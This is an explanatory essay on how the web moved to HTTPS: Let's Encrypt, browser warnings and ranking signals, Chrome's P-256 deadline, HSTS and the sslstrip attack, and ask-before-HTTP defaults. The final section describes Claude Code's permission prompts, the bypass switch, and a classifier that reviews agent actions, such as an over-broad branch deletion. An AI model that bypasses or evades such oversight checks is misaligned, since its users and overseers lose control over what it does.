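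Cost mattered more to small sites. Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates for 17% of the less-visited sites that had them, compared with 4% of the top sites. Aertsen and colleagues found that 98% of the domains Let's Encrypt certified in its first year were outside the top million.

Websites do not always use the certificates issued to them. Manousis and colleagues tried to open an encrypted connection to each domain that had obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate by May 2016. Only 54% of the domains that answered presented the Let's Encrypt certificate.

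Of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates, 54% used them, and the other 46% presented a different certificate, either from another authority or signed by the server itself. About 667,000 of these other domains were at OVH, which had obtained Let's Encrypt certificates in bulk but was still using ones from a commercial issuer. Manousis and colleagues thought that OVH had either made a mistake or not finished switching. The 54% therefore measures only the use of Let's Encrypt certificates, and it is unclear how many of the other sites had HTTPS that a browser would accept.

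Aertsen and colleagues ran a similar test that November on 25,000 randomly chosen domain names. Of these, 63% used their Let's Encrypt certificate and 11% used someone else's. Another 10% had no DNS record, so those sites may have closed. More than 70% of names that obtained a certificate still had a current one a year later.

Fraudsters could use the free certificates too. When Manousis and colleagues checked 100,000 of the domains against 67 antivirus services, at least one service flagged about 1% of them.

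Let's Encrypt increased the number of encrypted sites much more than the amount of encrypted browsing. By early 2019 it covered 58% of the website names reachable over HTTPS, but its certificates protected only 3.6% of new encrypted connections by users of Firefox's test version. Popular sites had mostly bought certificates elsewhere. In his review of 2016, Aas called Let's Encrypt a big part of that year's rise in encrypted page loads. That seems overstated, since its share of Firefox connections was still under half a percent in March 2017.

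### Speed and income

Moving to HTTPS also let operators use HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol published in 2015. It lets a browser fetch many of a page's files at once over a single connection. The main browsers supported HTTP/2 only over HTTPS, so operators needed a certificate to use it. Setting up an encrypted connection still takes extra messages, and users notice the delay most on slow mobile networks. But for a page with dozens of small files, the gain from HTTP/2 could outweigh that delay.

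The effect on income is harder to see from outside, but renewal rates give indirect evidence. Mirian and colleagues followed certificates that expired between August and December 2017 and found that only 0.05% of top sites and 0.08% of less-visited sites did not renew. If HTTPS had badly hurt advertising or search traffic, more operators would presumably have dropped it. However, these figures leave out sites that had not switched, and the sites with the most to lose, such as publishers tied to old advertising networks, were also the most likely to have put off switching.

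### The costs that remained

Chrome began to label some HTTP pages "not secure" in January 2017. By then Let's Encrypt had been issuing free certificates to the public for more than a year, and several large hosts had switched their customers to HTTPS. HTTPS had therefore become nearly free for most site owners before browsers began to penalise sites without it. Google's search preference for HTTPS came earlier, when most certificates still cost money, but it was a milder incentive than the browser warnings.

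Let's Encrypt will issue 64-day certificates by default from 10 February 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026), and plans to shorten them to 45 days a year later. This should have little effect on sites with working automated renewal. Anyone who still renews by hand will have to do it more often, and without the reminder emails that Let's Encrypt stopped sending in 2025.

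The web also depends heavily on one small nonprofit, Let's Encrypt. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) reports that 60.7% of all websites used it in January 2026. In *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025), Let's Encrypt describes how a faulty network change stopped it from issuing any certificates for 45 minutes. Existing certificates stay valid during an outage, so a short one does little harm. A mistake in the certificates themselves is worse. In January 2022, Let's Encrypt had to cancel about two million certificates because of an error in its checks.

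Devices on private networks remain the main gap, because Let's Encrypt can only certify a name or address that it can check from the public internet. A home router's settings page often has an address like 192.168.1.1, which many other routers also use, so a certificate for that address would not identify a particular router. Some manufacturers have worked around this. AVM, for example, gives each Fritz!Box router its own public name under myfritz.net, and the router then gets a certificate for that name.

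## How browser makers pressed websites to switch

Even when certificates were cheap, some site owners still had little reason to install one. HTTPS mainly benefits visitors, and in 2014 a site that stayed on HTTP looked normal in a browser. Over the next four years, Google and Mozilla made HTTP steadily less attractive to site owners. Both companies had a browser, and Google also had the dominant search engine.

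| Date | Who acted | What changed | What a site on HTTP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google, in its search engine | HTTPS pages got a small ranking advantage | Near-ties with HTTPS rivals |
| 2015–2016 | Mozilla and Google | Some browser features began to require HTTPS | Features such as the visitor's location |
| Early 2017 | Google and Mozilla | Warnings on HTTP pages asking for passwords or card numbers | Some trust at login and checkout |
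| July 2018 | Google, in Chrome | "Not secure" beside the address of every HTTP page | Its normal appearance |

### A tiebreaker in search results

Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) described HTTPS as initially "a very lightweight signal" in search rankings. The signal affected fewer than 1% of searches worldwide and counted for less than the quality of a page's content. Google said it might strengthen the signal after giving site owners time to switch.

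In 2015, Google's Gary Illyes described the HTTPS ranking signal as a possible tiebreaker between two otherwise equal results and said it was "perfectly fine" for a site not to switch (Search Engine Land, *Google's Gary Illyes*). In April 2017, he said Google had reconsidered giving the signal more weight and decided against it (Search Engine Roundtable, 2017). In 2019, he still advised site owners not to ignore the signal, because it measurably affected enough searches (Search Engine Roundtable, 2019).

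Search Engine Roundtable's *Google HTTPS Boost Still Goes To Insecure Pages* (2016) explains that Google decided which pages got the ranking boost by looking only at the first five characters of their addresses. A page whose address began with "https" got the boost even if its certificate was broken or some of its images still came over HTTP. An operator could therefore benefit without giving visitors a secure connection, although their browsers might then show a warning.

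At least one site turned HTTPS off instead. A reader commenting on the copy of the announcement that Google (2014) posted on its security blog described doing so at the request of a search-marketing colleague, who believed that Google was ranking the site lower because encryption made it slightly slower. Other readers pointed out that the blog sent visitors from HTTPS back to HTTP. These comments show only how some people reacted, but they suggest that some of Google's incentives conflicted at first.

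### Features that require HTTPS

Mozilla was more open about applying pressure. Richard Barnes, its security lead, who also helped build Let's Encrypt, proposed with Martin Thomson to make it "less appealing to deploy new things over HTTP", as Fortune (2015) reported. After a discussion on a public mailing list, Mozilla's *Deprecating Non-Secure HTTP* (2015) announced that Mozilla would set a date after which new browser features would work only on secure sites, and would gradually withdraw existing features from non-secure ones.

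The first part doesn't affect an old website until its owner wants a new feature, but the second can break a page that used to work. In April 2016, for example, version 50 of Chrome stopped giving HTTP pages the visitor's location, so a shop's "find my nearest branch" button could fail even though nobody had changed the page.

These restrictions also had a security purpose. An attacker on a network such as the café's can alter an HTTP page, and the altered page can do whatever the visitor has allowed the real one to do, such as read the visitor's location. Service workers, scripts that a browser keeps so a site can work offline, carry a greater risk. If browsers accepted them over HTTP, an attacker at the café could plant one in the visitor's browser and still control how the site behaved there days later.

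Felt and colleagues saw two main drawbacks to requiring HTTPS for a feature. The requirement would frustrate developers, and few sites would use the feature. Few websites used HTTPS by default in early 2017, so most developers had extra work to do before they could use such a feature. Still, of the four steps in the table, this requirement is the only one Felt and colleagues credit when explaining why top websites switched. They published too early to judge the 2018 label.

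### Warnings in the address bar

Browser warnings were modest in early 2017. Chrome put the words "Not secure" next to the address of an HTTP page that asked for a password or card number, and Firefox showed a padlock with a line through it. That October, Chrome began showing its label on any HTTP page when the visitor started typing. Chrome 68, released in July 2018, showed the label on all HTTP pages.

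Google's plan was public by 2015, when Tom's Hardware's *Mozilla Deprecating HTTP For A More Secure Web* reported that the company intended to mark HTTP sites as non-secure in several steps over the next few years.

One reason to go slowly is that people may stop noticing a warning they see all the time, a risk that Felt and colleagues raise. They recommend judging a permanent label by how long it would be on screen. In February 2017, a label on every HTTP page would have been on screen for 24% of the time people spent browsing in Chrome on Windows in the United States, and 56% in South Korea.

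Websites that ignored the "Not secure" label still worked, and it is hard to measure how much the label hurt them. A shop had reason to worry about customers seeing it while they were paying, but the owner of a hobby site may have lost little or nothing.

It is also unclear how much the 2018 label sped up the switch. Felt and colleagues predicted in early 2017 that, if adoption kept growing at the same rate, desktop browsing would be largely encrypted within two years. Google's later figures roughly match that forecast. However, some of the forecasters worked for the companies that were planning the warnings, so the forecast may already have included the warnings' effect.

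### The padlock

Browsers had shown a padlock on HTTPS pages since the 1990s. It meant that the connection was encrypted and that the certificate matched the address, but many users took it to mean, often wrongly, that the website was safe. Google said in 2023 that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research had correctly understood the icon, and that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, displayed it. Version 117 of Chrome, released in September 2023, replaced the padlock with a neutral icon of two sliders that opens the site's settings.

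Mistaking the padlock for a sign that a website was trustworthy became more dangerous as HTTPS spread. When certificates were expensive and rare, a padlock was weak evidence of an established business. Free certificates removed that evidence, because a fraudster could get one in minutes, but people had already learned to "look for the padlock." Users could misread a badge on an AI product in the same way, for example by taking a mark that means a coding agent's sandbox is on as a promise that the agent will do no damage.

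Many people never noticed the padlock. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks. When the researchers removed the signs of HTTPS from the login page, no participant withheld a password. Some were role-playing with invented accounts, which may have made them careless, but others were using their own accounts.

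A missing padlock is harder to spot than a visible "Not secure", so that result may make the newer label look weaker than it is. But Chrome's developers also came to think the label was too weak. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) note that users can miss passive warnings, and that a browser has no time to show one when an HTTP address immediately redirects to another page. Their most serious objection is that the label appears only after the browser has exposed the user's data. This was their argument for the default of October 2026, under which Chrome asks users before it connects over HTTP.

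If so few visitors notice the label, it may have mainly influenced the people who run websites. They see their site every day and have to answer when the boss asks why Chrome labels it insecure. This is a guess, but it is consistent with accounts of technical staff who used bad grades from Secure the News to win an argument at work.

### Why websites gave in

Website operators cannot choose their visitors' browsers. A few browsers handle nearly all web traffic, and Chrome alone handles well over half. An operator could ignore a poor grade from EFF, which most visitors would never see, but could avoid Chrome's "Not secure" label only by switching to HTTPS.

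To make a connection, the browser also has to find out whether it is secure, so enforcing the rule takes no inspectors and hardly any judgement. The same test works for a bank and a bakery. An app store or cloud platform that wanted to press AI developers in this way would need a test of their defaults that was nearly as easy to apply.

Pressure from browsers also helped with advertising networks that did not support HTTPS, over which a single publisher had little influence. One reader of Google's 2014 announcement, whose employer had switched early and lost some advertisements, thought the market would have to move together. Browser warnings threatened all publishers, which gave the networks a reason to support HTTPS.

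The browser makers did very little of the work. Google could write the code for a label once, while millions of website operators had to get certificates, fix old links and find new suppliers.

### What browser makers had to gain or lose

Google had already encrypted its main services, so the warnings did not put them at risk. It also had a commercial interest in encryption, because it earns most of its money from advertising and HTTPS stops internet providers from inserting their own advertisements into pages or reading what people do on them. Some readers in 2014 suspected a hidden agenda. Google's motives were probably mixed, but in this case its interests and its users' largely coincided.

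The main risk for a browser maker was losing users. If Chrome had refused to open HTTP pages in 2015, people would have opened them in another browser and blamed Chrome rather than the websites. DeBlasio and colleagues write that while HTTP was still common, the label was the strongest warning a browser could give without breaking the user's experience.

Google's search engine faced a similar limit. The best answer to a question was often on an HTTP page, and ranking that page lower would have made Google's results worse. This may be why the company never strengthened the ranking signal, though Illyes gave no reason in his remark. In both products, Google pressed hardest when the burden fell on others and held back when its own product would have suffered. When AI developers set their own safety defaults, their own products are more often the ones that would suffer.

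### The P-256 deadline

A decision announced on 3 December 2026 placed a much larger burden on Google itself. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) said that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type. ECDSA is a digital signature method, and P-256 is one of the mathematical curves it can use. When someone visits a website whose certificate depends on such a key, Chrome will show a full-page warning.

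An authority's secret key matters more than a single website's, because anyone who worked out the authority's key could sign a certificate for the pharmacy's name and impersonate the pharmacy in the café. The pharmacy could not prevent this by buying its own certificate from another authority, because browsers accept certificates from any authority they trust, and only the browser maker can remove that trust.

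The day before Google's announcement, the NSA urged the operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography now in use. Neither document named an algorithm, according to Hurst (2026) in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*. Rudra (2026), in *Mozilla Is Fast-Tracking Post-Quantum Encryption in Firefox to Keep You Protected*, reports that Mozilla has no inside information but is acting on the assumption that a well-resourced state may already be able to break at least one widely used system.

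Hurst, who founded Google's own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, found that the rule would affect 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys that Chrome trusted, belonging to eight of the 43 companies in its programme. About 23% of all unexpired website certificates depended on one of these certificates, close to Google's own estimate of 25%. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, quotes a security executive who said that more than half of the certificates issued in November contained P-256 keys. That higher figure seems to count websites' own keys, which Chrome's rule does not check.

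Most site owners will not have to do anything, because nearly all the affected certificates expire before the deadline and the authority or hosting company can issue the replacements under a different key. The short lifetimes and automatic renewals that Let's Encrypt promoted make a potentially huge repair job routine. Let's Encrypt's own certificates are unaffected because it signs with keys on a larger curve, P-384, or with another type of key.

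The certificate authorities have to do the work, above all Google Trust Services, which accounts for 15.2 of Hurst's 23 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for Sectigo and 2.0 for SSL.com. Google Trust Services had chosen P-256 because its signatures are smaller and faster to check, and unlike most of the other seven companies, it had no intermediate certificates on a larger curve to switch to. It now has to make the change over the holidays, when many technical teams avoid changing anything important.

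So Google will take on a lot of engineering work when it considers a threat serious enough. But a rich company can absorb that work, and if it is finished in time, hardly any Chrome user will notice. Blocking HTTP in 2015, by contrast, would have driven users away.

Website operators had years to prepare for the "Not secure" label, but this time Google gave them 102 days. Rudra reports that Mozilla intends to consult the affected authorities before publishing its own plan. That will make little difference to most websites, since few can accept a full-page warning in Chrome even if Firefox still lets visitors in.

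### Objections and replies

The P-256 decision is a good example of what critics of browser makers dislike. One company set a deadline for a quarter of the web's certificates, and outsiders cannot check the evidence behind it. Simons (2026) asked Google whether the decision was connected to the government's disclosure, but the company had not replied when *Chrome will start showing a full-page warning for some websites in March* was published. Secrecy may be justified while the weakness can still be exploited, but it means everyone else has to trust Google's judgement.

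Complaints about concentrated power go back at least to 2014, when one reader compared Google's ranking signal to the Stamp Act, the tax on printed paper that Britain imposed on its American colonies in 1765. Mozilla answered the following year that it was not acting alone, citing calls for universal encryption from internet standards bodies and the US government, as well as its own public discussion. That is a reasonable defense of the goal, but a weaker defense of pressing websites to switch, because website owners had no vote on the decision and no way to appeal it.

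The essay *Deprecating HTTP*, by an employee of the network company Akamai, makes a narrower objection. It supports HTTPS and expects free certificates to remove the cost, but opposes Mozilla's plan to deny HTTP sites new features that have nothing to do with security. The Chrome team had restricted only sensitive features. Blocking an HTTP page from reading a visitor's location protects the visitor, but denying the site a new layout tool only punishes it. Mozilla adopted the broader rule in January 2018, with exceptions such as features that other browsers already offered over HTTP.

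Small sites had a stronger case against switching in 2014 than they did later. Certificates cost money, and readers complained that HTTPS also required a separate internet address for each site. Others replied that a newer technique let many secure sites share one address. Still, one reader who used GitHub's free hosting wanted HTTPS but couldn't get it. Until Let's Encrypt opened, Google's ranking signal therefore rewarded sites partly for having money or a host that supported HTTPS.

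Several readers also asked why a site with no login page needed encryption. One reply was that an attacker can still spy on the site's visitors and tamper with its pages, even if their content is harmless.

Abandoned sites are a harder case because nobody is there to respond to the pressure. The "Not secure" label did these sites limited harm, since people could still read the pages, but withdrawing features could break them permanently. The P-256 rule should add little to this damage. A host that renews certificates automatically will replace an abandoned site's certificate along with the rest, and a certificate that only the absent owner could renew would soon expire and trigger a warning anyway.

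Owners of old devices got the least convincing replies. In 2014, one reader described companies that kept old computers to run specialised programs that were too expensive to replace. The technique for sharing an address did not work in Internet Explorer on Windows XP. Other readers correctly answered that Microsoft had stopped supporting XP, but this did not help people who still used it. A similar problem arose in 2020, when Let's Encrypt estimated that about a third of Android devices were too old to recognise its own root certificate. It arranged for IdenTrust to keep vouching for it for another three years, so most of those phones continued to work.

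The move away from P-256 should disrupt old equipment less than those changes did. Rudra reports that even servers limited to TLS 1.2, an encryption standard from 2008, can use P-384, and Chrome's rule exempts private authorities that organisations set up for their own machines. The later move to post-quantum cryptography may disrupt old equipment more. The NSA warns that some security functions built into hardware can never be updated, so the owner would have to replace the device.

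## How secure-only browsing went from an option to the default

Even when almost all browsing was encrypted, browsers still opened HTTP pages without asking the user. The remaining step was to make secure-only mode the default. In this mode, the browser tries HTTPS for every page and asks the user before falling back to HTTP. Firefox calls it HTTPS-Only Mode, and Chrome now calls it "Always Use Secure Connections". Firefox also has a weaker setting, HTTPS-First, which falls back to HTTP without asking.

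### Why one request is enough

An attacker does not need much unencrypted browsing to work with. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike presented a tool called sslstrip, which automates SSL stripping. In the café, the attack goes like this:

1. The customer types the pharmacy's name or follows an old link, and the browser sends a request over HTTP.
2. The pharmacy's server would normally redirect the browser to its HTTPS address. The attacker intercepts the request and opens a separate HTTPS connection to the pharmacy.
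3. The pharmacy sends its page to the attacker, who changes the "https" links to "http" and passes the page on unencrypted.
4. The customer logs in. The attacker reads the password and forwards it to the pharmacy over HTTPS.

The pharmacy sees what looks like an ordinary encrypted visit. The customer's browser gives no certificate warning because it has received no certificate. An observant customer might notice the "Not secure" label, but the browser shows the same label whether a site has no HTTPS or someone has stripped it.

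If an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS page, the browser shows no label, but an attacker can still answer the initial HTTP request with a malicious page. Thompson and colleagues write that software for hijacking requests is easy to get, and that attackers have used HTTP to compromise people's devices in a targeted attack.

### What a website could do about it

HSTS, a web standard since 2012, lets a website close most of this gap. The server adds a line such as `Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000` to its encrypted responses. For the next 31,536,000 seconds, or one year, the browser changes any HTTP address on the site to HTTPS before sending a request. If the site's certificate is invalid during that time, the browser must end the connection, and the user cannot click past the error.

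The first visit is the weak point because browsers ignore the HSTS line if it arrives over HTTP. The protection starts only after the customer has reached the real pharmacy over HTTPS at least once, and it lapses if the customer stays away for longer than the set period.

Browsers therefore come with a built-in list of sites that they open only over HTTPS. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, reports slightly over 106,000 entries in Firefox's copy. A list of that length protects a lot of browsing because most traffic goes to a few popular sites, but it cannot cover the whole web.

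Like HTTPS Everywhere, which users had to install, HSTS is opt-in, because each website's operator has to configure it. Thompson (2022), in *Intent to Prototype*, complained that browsers still sent HTTP requests to sites that supported HTTPS unless the operator had completed "a series of elaborate configuration steps". A browser default would not depend on users installing an extension or operators configuring HSTS.

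### An option that few people turned on

Firefox 83 introduced HTTPS-Only Mode in November 2020 as an opt-in setting. According to Mozilla's *Firefox 83 introduces HTTPS-Only Mode*, with the mode on, the browser tried HTTPS for every site and showed an error page asking for permission when that failed. Mozilla credited EFF with pioneering a similar mode in HTTPS Everywhere and predicted that browsers would eventually be able to require HTTPS for all websites.

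Chrome followed with an opt-in setting in September 2021, although Thompson and colleagues, who work on Chrome, say it launched in 2022. Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark, also of Google, announced the setting in July 2021 for Chrome 94. On the day Chrome 94 was released that September, EFF published instructions for finding the switch, and XDA Developers' *Chrome 94 brings HTTPS-First mode, Chrome Sharing Hub and more* also reported it as part of the stable release. EFF later added a second way to reach the setting, through Chrome's experimental options, so perhaps some users could not see the switch at first and Thompson and colleagues were counting from a later date.

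Mozilla's *HTTPS-First in Firefox 136* (2025) reports that less than 1% of users enable Firefox's version. Mozilla blamed this partly on the feature being opt-in, since only people who already understood it or read through the long settings pages would find it. It also blamed the "rather scary" warning that users got on sites without HTTPS.

Kerschbaumer and colleagues, who work at Mozilla, add that about two million people had ever turned the mode on, and about a third of them had turned it off again. They conclude that users care about security but care slightly more about browsing without interruptions. The numbers don't quite support that, because everyone in the two million had sought out the setting. These users were probably keener on security than most people, and the mode they chose interrupts more than Chrome's later default does. The numbers don't show how many ordinary users would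 keep a mode that interrupted less and was already on.

There was also a technical reason not to force HTTPS on everyone in 2020. *A Deeper Look at Web Content Availability and Consistency over HTTP/S*, by Paracha, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, compared up to 250 pages from each of about 68,000 websites over HTTP and HTTPS. All of the sites had a front page that worked over HTTPS. On 1.5% of them, at least one page was available only over HTTP. On 3.7%, at least one address returned substantially different content over HTTPS, usually because of a faulty redirect. For example, one history site for children showed its normal page over HTTP but the server's blank default page over HTTPS.

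These shares are small but spread across both popular and unpopular sites. The second problem is also hard for a browser to detect, because a server that returns the wrong page over HTTPS still appears to be working.

### Upgrading without asking

Browser makers next tried a default that nobody would notice. With silent upgrading, the browser changes an HTTP address to HTTPS and automatically returns to HTTP if that fails. Chrome's version allows three seconds for the HTTPS attempt and, if it fails, stops trying to upgrade that site for seven days.

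Google introduced the change slowly. Thompson (2023), in *Intent to Ship*, reported the progress on a public mailing list:

| Date in 2023 | Share of Chrome users with silent upgrading |
|---|---|
| 19 July | 1% |
| 1 September | 20% |
| 5 October | 35% |
| 16 October | On its way to 100% |

In the 1% trial, unencrypted requests fell substantially and pages loaded no more slowly. Part of the browser may have crashed slightly more often, but the team could not find a cause and went ahead cautiously.

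The complaints came after the full launch. Some mobile networks add the customer's phone number to unencrypted requests, and websites use it to log people in or charge purchases to their phone bill. An employee of a European mobile payment company wrote that a few operators, including some in Poland, offered no other way to identify customers, and that the upgrade had disrupted previously automatic payments. Google could hardly accommodate this method fully, since it relies on the network altering people's requests, which HTTPS is designed to prevent.

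Another reply described a problem with the fallback. Some companies route their staff's browsing through a proxy, a server that passes requests on to websites. If the proxy accepts the HTTPS connection but the website behind it has a faulty setup, Chrome treats the upgrade as successful and never tries HTTP, so the user gets an error from the proxy. According to this reply, proxy operators had to advise administrators to turn the feature off, which also removed it for sites where it worked.

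Other browsers adopted silent upgrading too. Jürgens, Friedberger and colleagues report that Safari added it in version 18.2, in December 2024. Firefox had used it in private windows since 2021 and extended it to all browsing in March 2025, under the name HTTPS-First.

Before that extension, the Mozilla researchers had studied data from over 140 million Firefox users. More than 90% of page loads already requested an HTTPS address. Firefox upgraded another 1.7%, mostly because of HSTS, and 7.9% stayed on HTTP. That 7.9% included 5.5 percentage points from local networks and only 2.4 from the public web. In the first three weeks after the extension, HTTPS-First upgraded 57% of everything that could be upgraded. Mozilla estimates that encrypted requests rose by at least 1.5%, though it warns that web traffic also varies with the season.

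If a site supports HTTPS, silent upgrading protects its visitors from someone who only listens to the café's network. As Mozilla acknowledges, it does not stop an attacker who can interfere with the connection. Such an attacker can block the HTTPS attempt and wait for the browser to fall back to HTTP.

| Situation | Silent upgrading | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| The site supports HTTPS | Opens over HTTPS | Opens over HTTPS |
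| The site has no HTTPS | Opens over HTTP | Asks, and opens over HTTP if the user agrees |
| An attacker blocks HTTPS | Opens over HTTP, exposed to the attacker | Asks, and the attack works only if the user agrees |

When HTTPS fails, a browser that upgrades silently loads the HTTP version, while one that asks first warns the user and waits for permission. The two defaults otherwise work the same way, and the user doesn't have to do anything. Silent upgrading made it easier for Google to introduce the ask-first default, because Google could see which sites still failed and find faults in the fallback before they triggered warnings.

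### Asking first

Google said in 2021 that it would explore making the secure-only mode the default. In 2023 it said this was still the goal but the web was not ready. It then developed a milder version of the mode. Windows Report's *Google Chrome tests Balanced HTTPS-First Mode for fewer Warnings* quotes a note from Chrome's developers saying this version would warn users only when the developers could reasonably expect a site to support HTTPS. They called it "obviously less secure" than the full mode, but wanted to limit warning fatigue.

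In 2025 Google turned on the milder version by default for a small percentage of Chrome 141 users. Satisfied with the results, it announced in October that everyone would get it by default a year later. In April 2026, Chrome 147 extended the default to the more than one billion people who had opted in to Enhanced Safe Browsing, Chrome's stronger protection against dangerous sites and downloads. These users were a sensible group to start with because they had already shown some interest in security, though they may have been more patient than the average user. On 21 October 2026 DeBlasio and colleagues announced that the default now applied to all users.

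Tor Browser turned on this protection by default more than four years before Chrome, although Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports Google's claim that Chrome is the first browser to do so for all users. Tor Browser is based on Firefox and hides its users' identity by sending their traffic through a chain of volunteers' servers. Tor Project's *New Release* (2022) announced that version 11.5 had HTTPS-Only Mode on by default on desktop computers, with a "Continue to HTTP Site" button. Tor Project's *Tor Browser 12.0* extended the default to Android.

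The Tor Project had a stronger reason to act early. The last server in Tor's chain, called the exit relay, can read and alter anything a user sends over HTTP. Some people had set up exit relays to do this. Tor users had also chosen a slower browser for privacy, so an occasional warning was unlikely to drive them away.

Google's claim holds among the big general-purpose browsers. Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, a guide for website operators, notes that Safari, Firefox and Edge all upgrade to HTTPS but warn only users who have turned that option on. Mozilla made upgrading without a warning its default after seeing how few people wanted the warnings, while Google kept the warning and tried to make it rare.

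### How Google kept the warnings rare

Much of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private addresses, such as a router's settings page. Thompson and colleagues report that 84% of all page visits on Linux used HTTPS, compared with nearly 97% of visits to public sites. On Windows, counting only public sites raised the figure from 95% to 98%. On Android and Mac, more than 99% of visits to public sites used HTTPS.

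The default therefore shows no warning for private addresses, where only someone on the same local network can tamper with the connection. This leaves a risk on shared networks, but people who want those warnings too can choose the stricter mode.

If someone opens 700 pages a week in Chrome on Windows and 5% of them use HTTP, warning about every HTTP page would produce 35 warnings a week. Roughly 21 of those would be for private addresses, assuming that nearly all visits to such addresses use HTTP. Exempting private addresses would leave about 14 warnings a week, or one for every 50 pages. Two warnings a day would still be enough to make many people look for a way to turn them off.

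Chrome avoids most of those 14 by saving the user's choice. Once someone agrees to open an HTTP site, Chrome doesn't show the warning for that site again unless they go about two weeks without visiting it. Each visit restarts the two weeks, so a hobbyist who reads an old forum every day may see the warning only once.

In the Chrome 141 experiment, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Warnings were even rarer in early data from the full launch. Pogorelec quotes Google's figures that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week and less than 1% saw three or more. Warning rates were lower on phones.

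Remembering answers probably explains only part of the drop from 14 to less than one. The 14 is an average, which a minority of people who use HTTP sites heavily can raise. The typical user may open very few HTTP pages in the first place.

Google also tried to reduce the number of HTTP sites before the launch by contacting companies responsible for the most HTTP visits, and it expected them to switch in time. For many of them the work was not especially hard, but they had not got round to it. Often they used HTTP only for a redirect that their visitors never saw.

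Some manufacturers had a better reason to stay on HTTP. A web page that sets up a printer or camera may need to send commands to the device over the home network, and the device usually has no certificate. Browsers block HTTPS pages from sending these commands over HTTP, so manufacturers kept the setup page on HTTP as well. Chrome now lets an HTTPS page contact the device if the user gives permission, so the setup page no longer needs to use HTTP.

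Redirects can still cause confusing warnings. The Chromium guide describes a site that works over HTTPS at www.example.com but not at example.com. A visitor who types the shorter name gets a warning, agrees to continue and arrives at a secure page. Several redirects in a row without HTTPS can trigger several warnings. Only the site's operator can fix this, and complaints from visitors may finally prompt them to do it.

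Users can still turn the setting off, and Chrome keeps the choice of those who had set it before the launch. Employers can exempt particular sites, lock the default on for their staff, or disable it.

The memory feature weakens security because a single mistake can last for weeks. If the customer in the café agrees to open the pharmacy's site over HTTP while an attacker is blocking HTTPS, Chrome will not ask again on the next visit. Asking every time would in theory catch more attacks, but it would probably catch fewer if people stopped reading the question.

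### What people do when a browser warns them

Browsers show a full-page warning when a site's certificate fails their checks. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how people respond to these and other security warnings, using reports from Chrome and Firefox on more than 25 million of them. Users continued past 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only about a third of Firefox's.

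The 70% is a share of warnings, not people, so someone who dismissed the same warning every morning was counted many times. This affects the comparison between the browsers because Firefox, by default, permanently stored a user's decision to continue, while Chrome soon showed the warning again. The Firefox warning also looked different and took more clicks to get past. But users continued past only about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, so they were not ignoring every warning.

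Google then redesigned the certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the redesign, which was meant to help people understand the danger and turn back more often. The researchers simplified the text, made the button that leads back to safety prominent, and put the link for continuing behind another click. The new layout led nearly 30% more of all the users who saw a warning to choose the safe option. People still did not understand the warning much better, which the researchers called a failure.

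*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) tested six rules for how long Chrome should remember a decision to continue past a certificate warning. Repeated warnings about a site the user considers safe make the browser less credible, but remembering the decision forever makes one mistake permanent, so Chrome settled on a week. The two-week memory for HTTP sites follows the same reasoning but is more lenient, particularly since each visit renews it.

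People ignore warnings for reasons besides constant repetition. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when they encountered a real warning. Their stated reasons varied a lot with the situation, and no single problem, such as having grown used to warnings, explained most decisions to continue.

These findings apply only partly to the HTTP warning. Most people who see it will have reached an old site whose owner never set up HTTPS, and continuing will usually do them no harm, so a high click-through rate on such sites would not mean that the default had failed. The important test is whether people turn back when the warning appears for their bank's or pharmacy's site, which they have opened many times without a warning. Google's launch figures count how often warnings appear, but not how people respond to them or how many people have switched the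 setting off.

A bank or pharmacy can use HSTS to prevent customers from choosing to use HTTP instead. If Chrome already has the site's HSTS policy on record, it won't fall back to HTTP when HTTPS fails. It shows an ordinary connection error with no button to continue.

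## When a safe default costs the user convenience

Google could make Chrome's warning the default because most people rarely see it. A coding agent edits files and runs commands all day, so asking for approval by default interrupts the user constantly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to approval prompts, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic concluded that many users were clicking through the prompts by reflex, and in August 2026 it changed the default to auto mode.

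### From asking every time to a second model

Before the change, Claude Code started in Manual mode, so a developer fixing a bug in the pharmacy's online shop had to approve each edit, test run and download. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this "a safe default" but conceded that nobody could start a large task and walk away.

Developers could avoid the prompts by clicking "don't ask again" for a kind of command, writing a rule that approved certain commands in advance, or starting Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` switch, which turned on bypass mode. A sandbox would have been safer, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it high-maintenance, because users have to configure it for each new capability.

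Auto mode is meant to be a middle ground between constant permission prompts and none. The agent can edit files inside the project without review, since the developer can usually undo those edits later. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, a classifier compares the agent's next action with the developer's request. If the developer says "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of the code), the classifier should stop the agent from deleting branches on the company's shared server, because the developer may have meant only the local ones.

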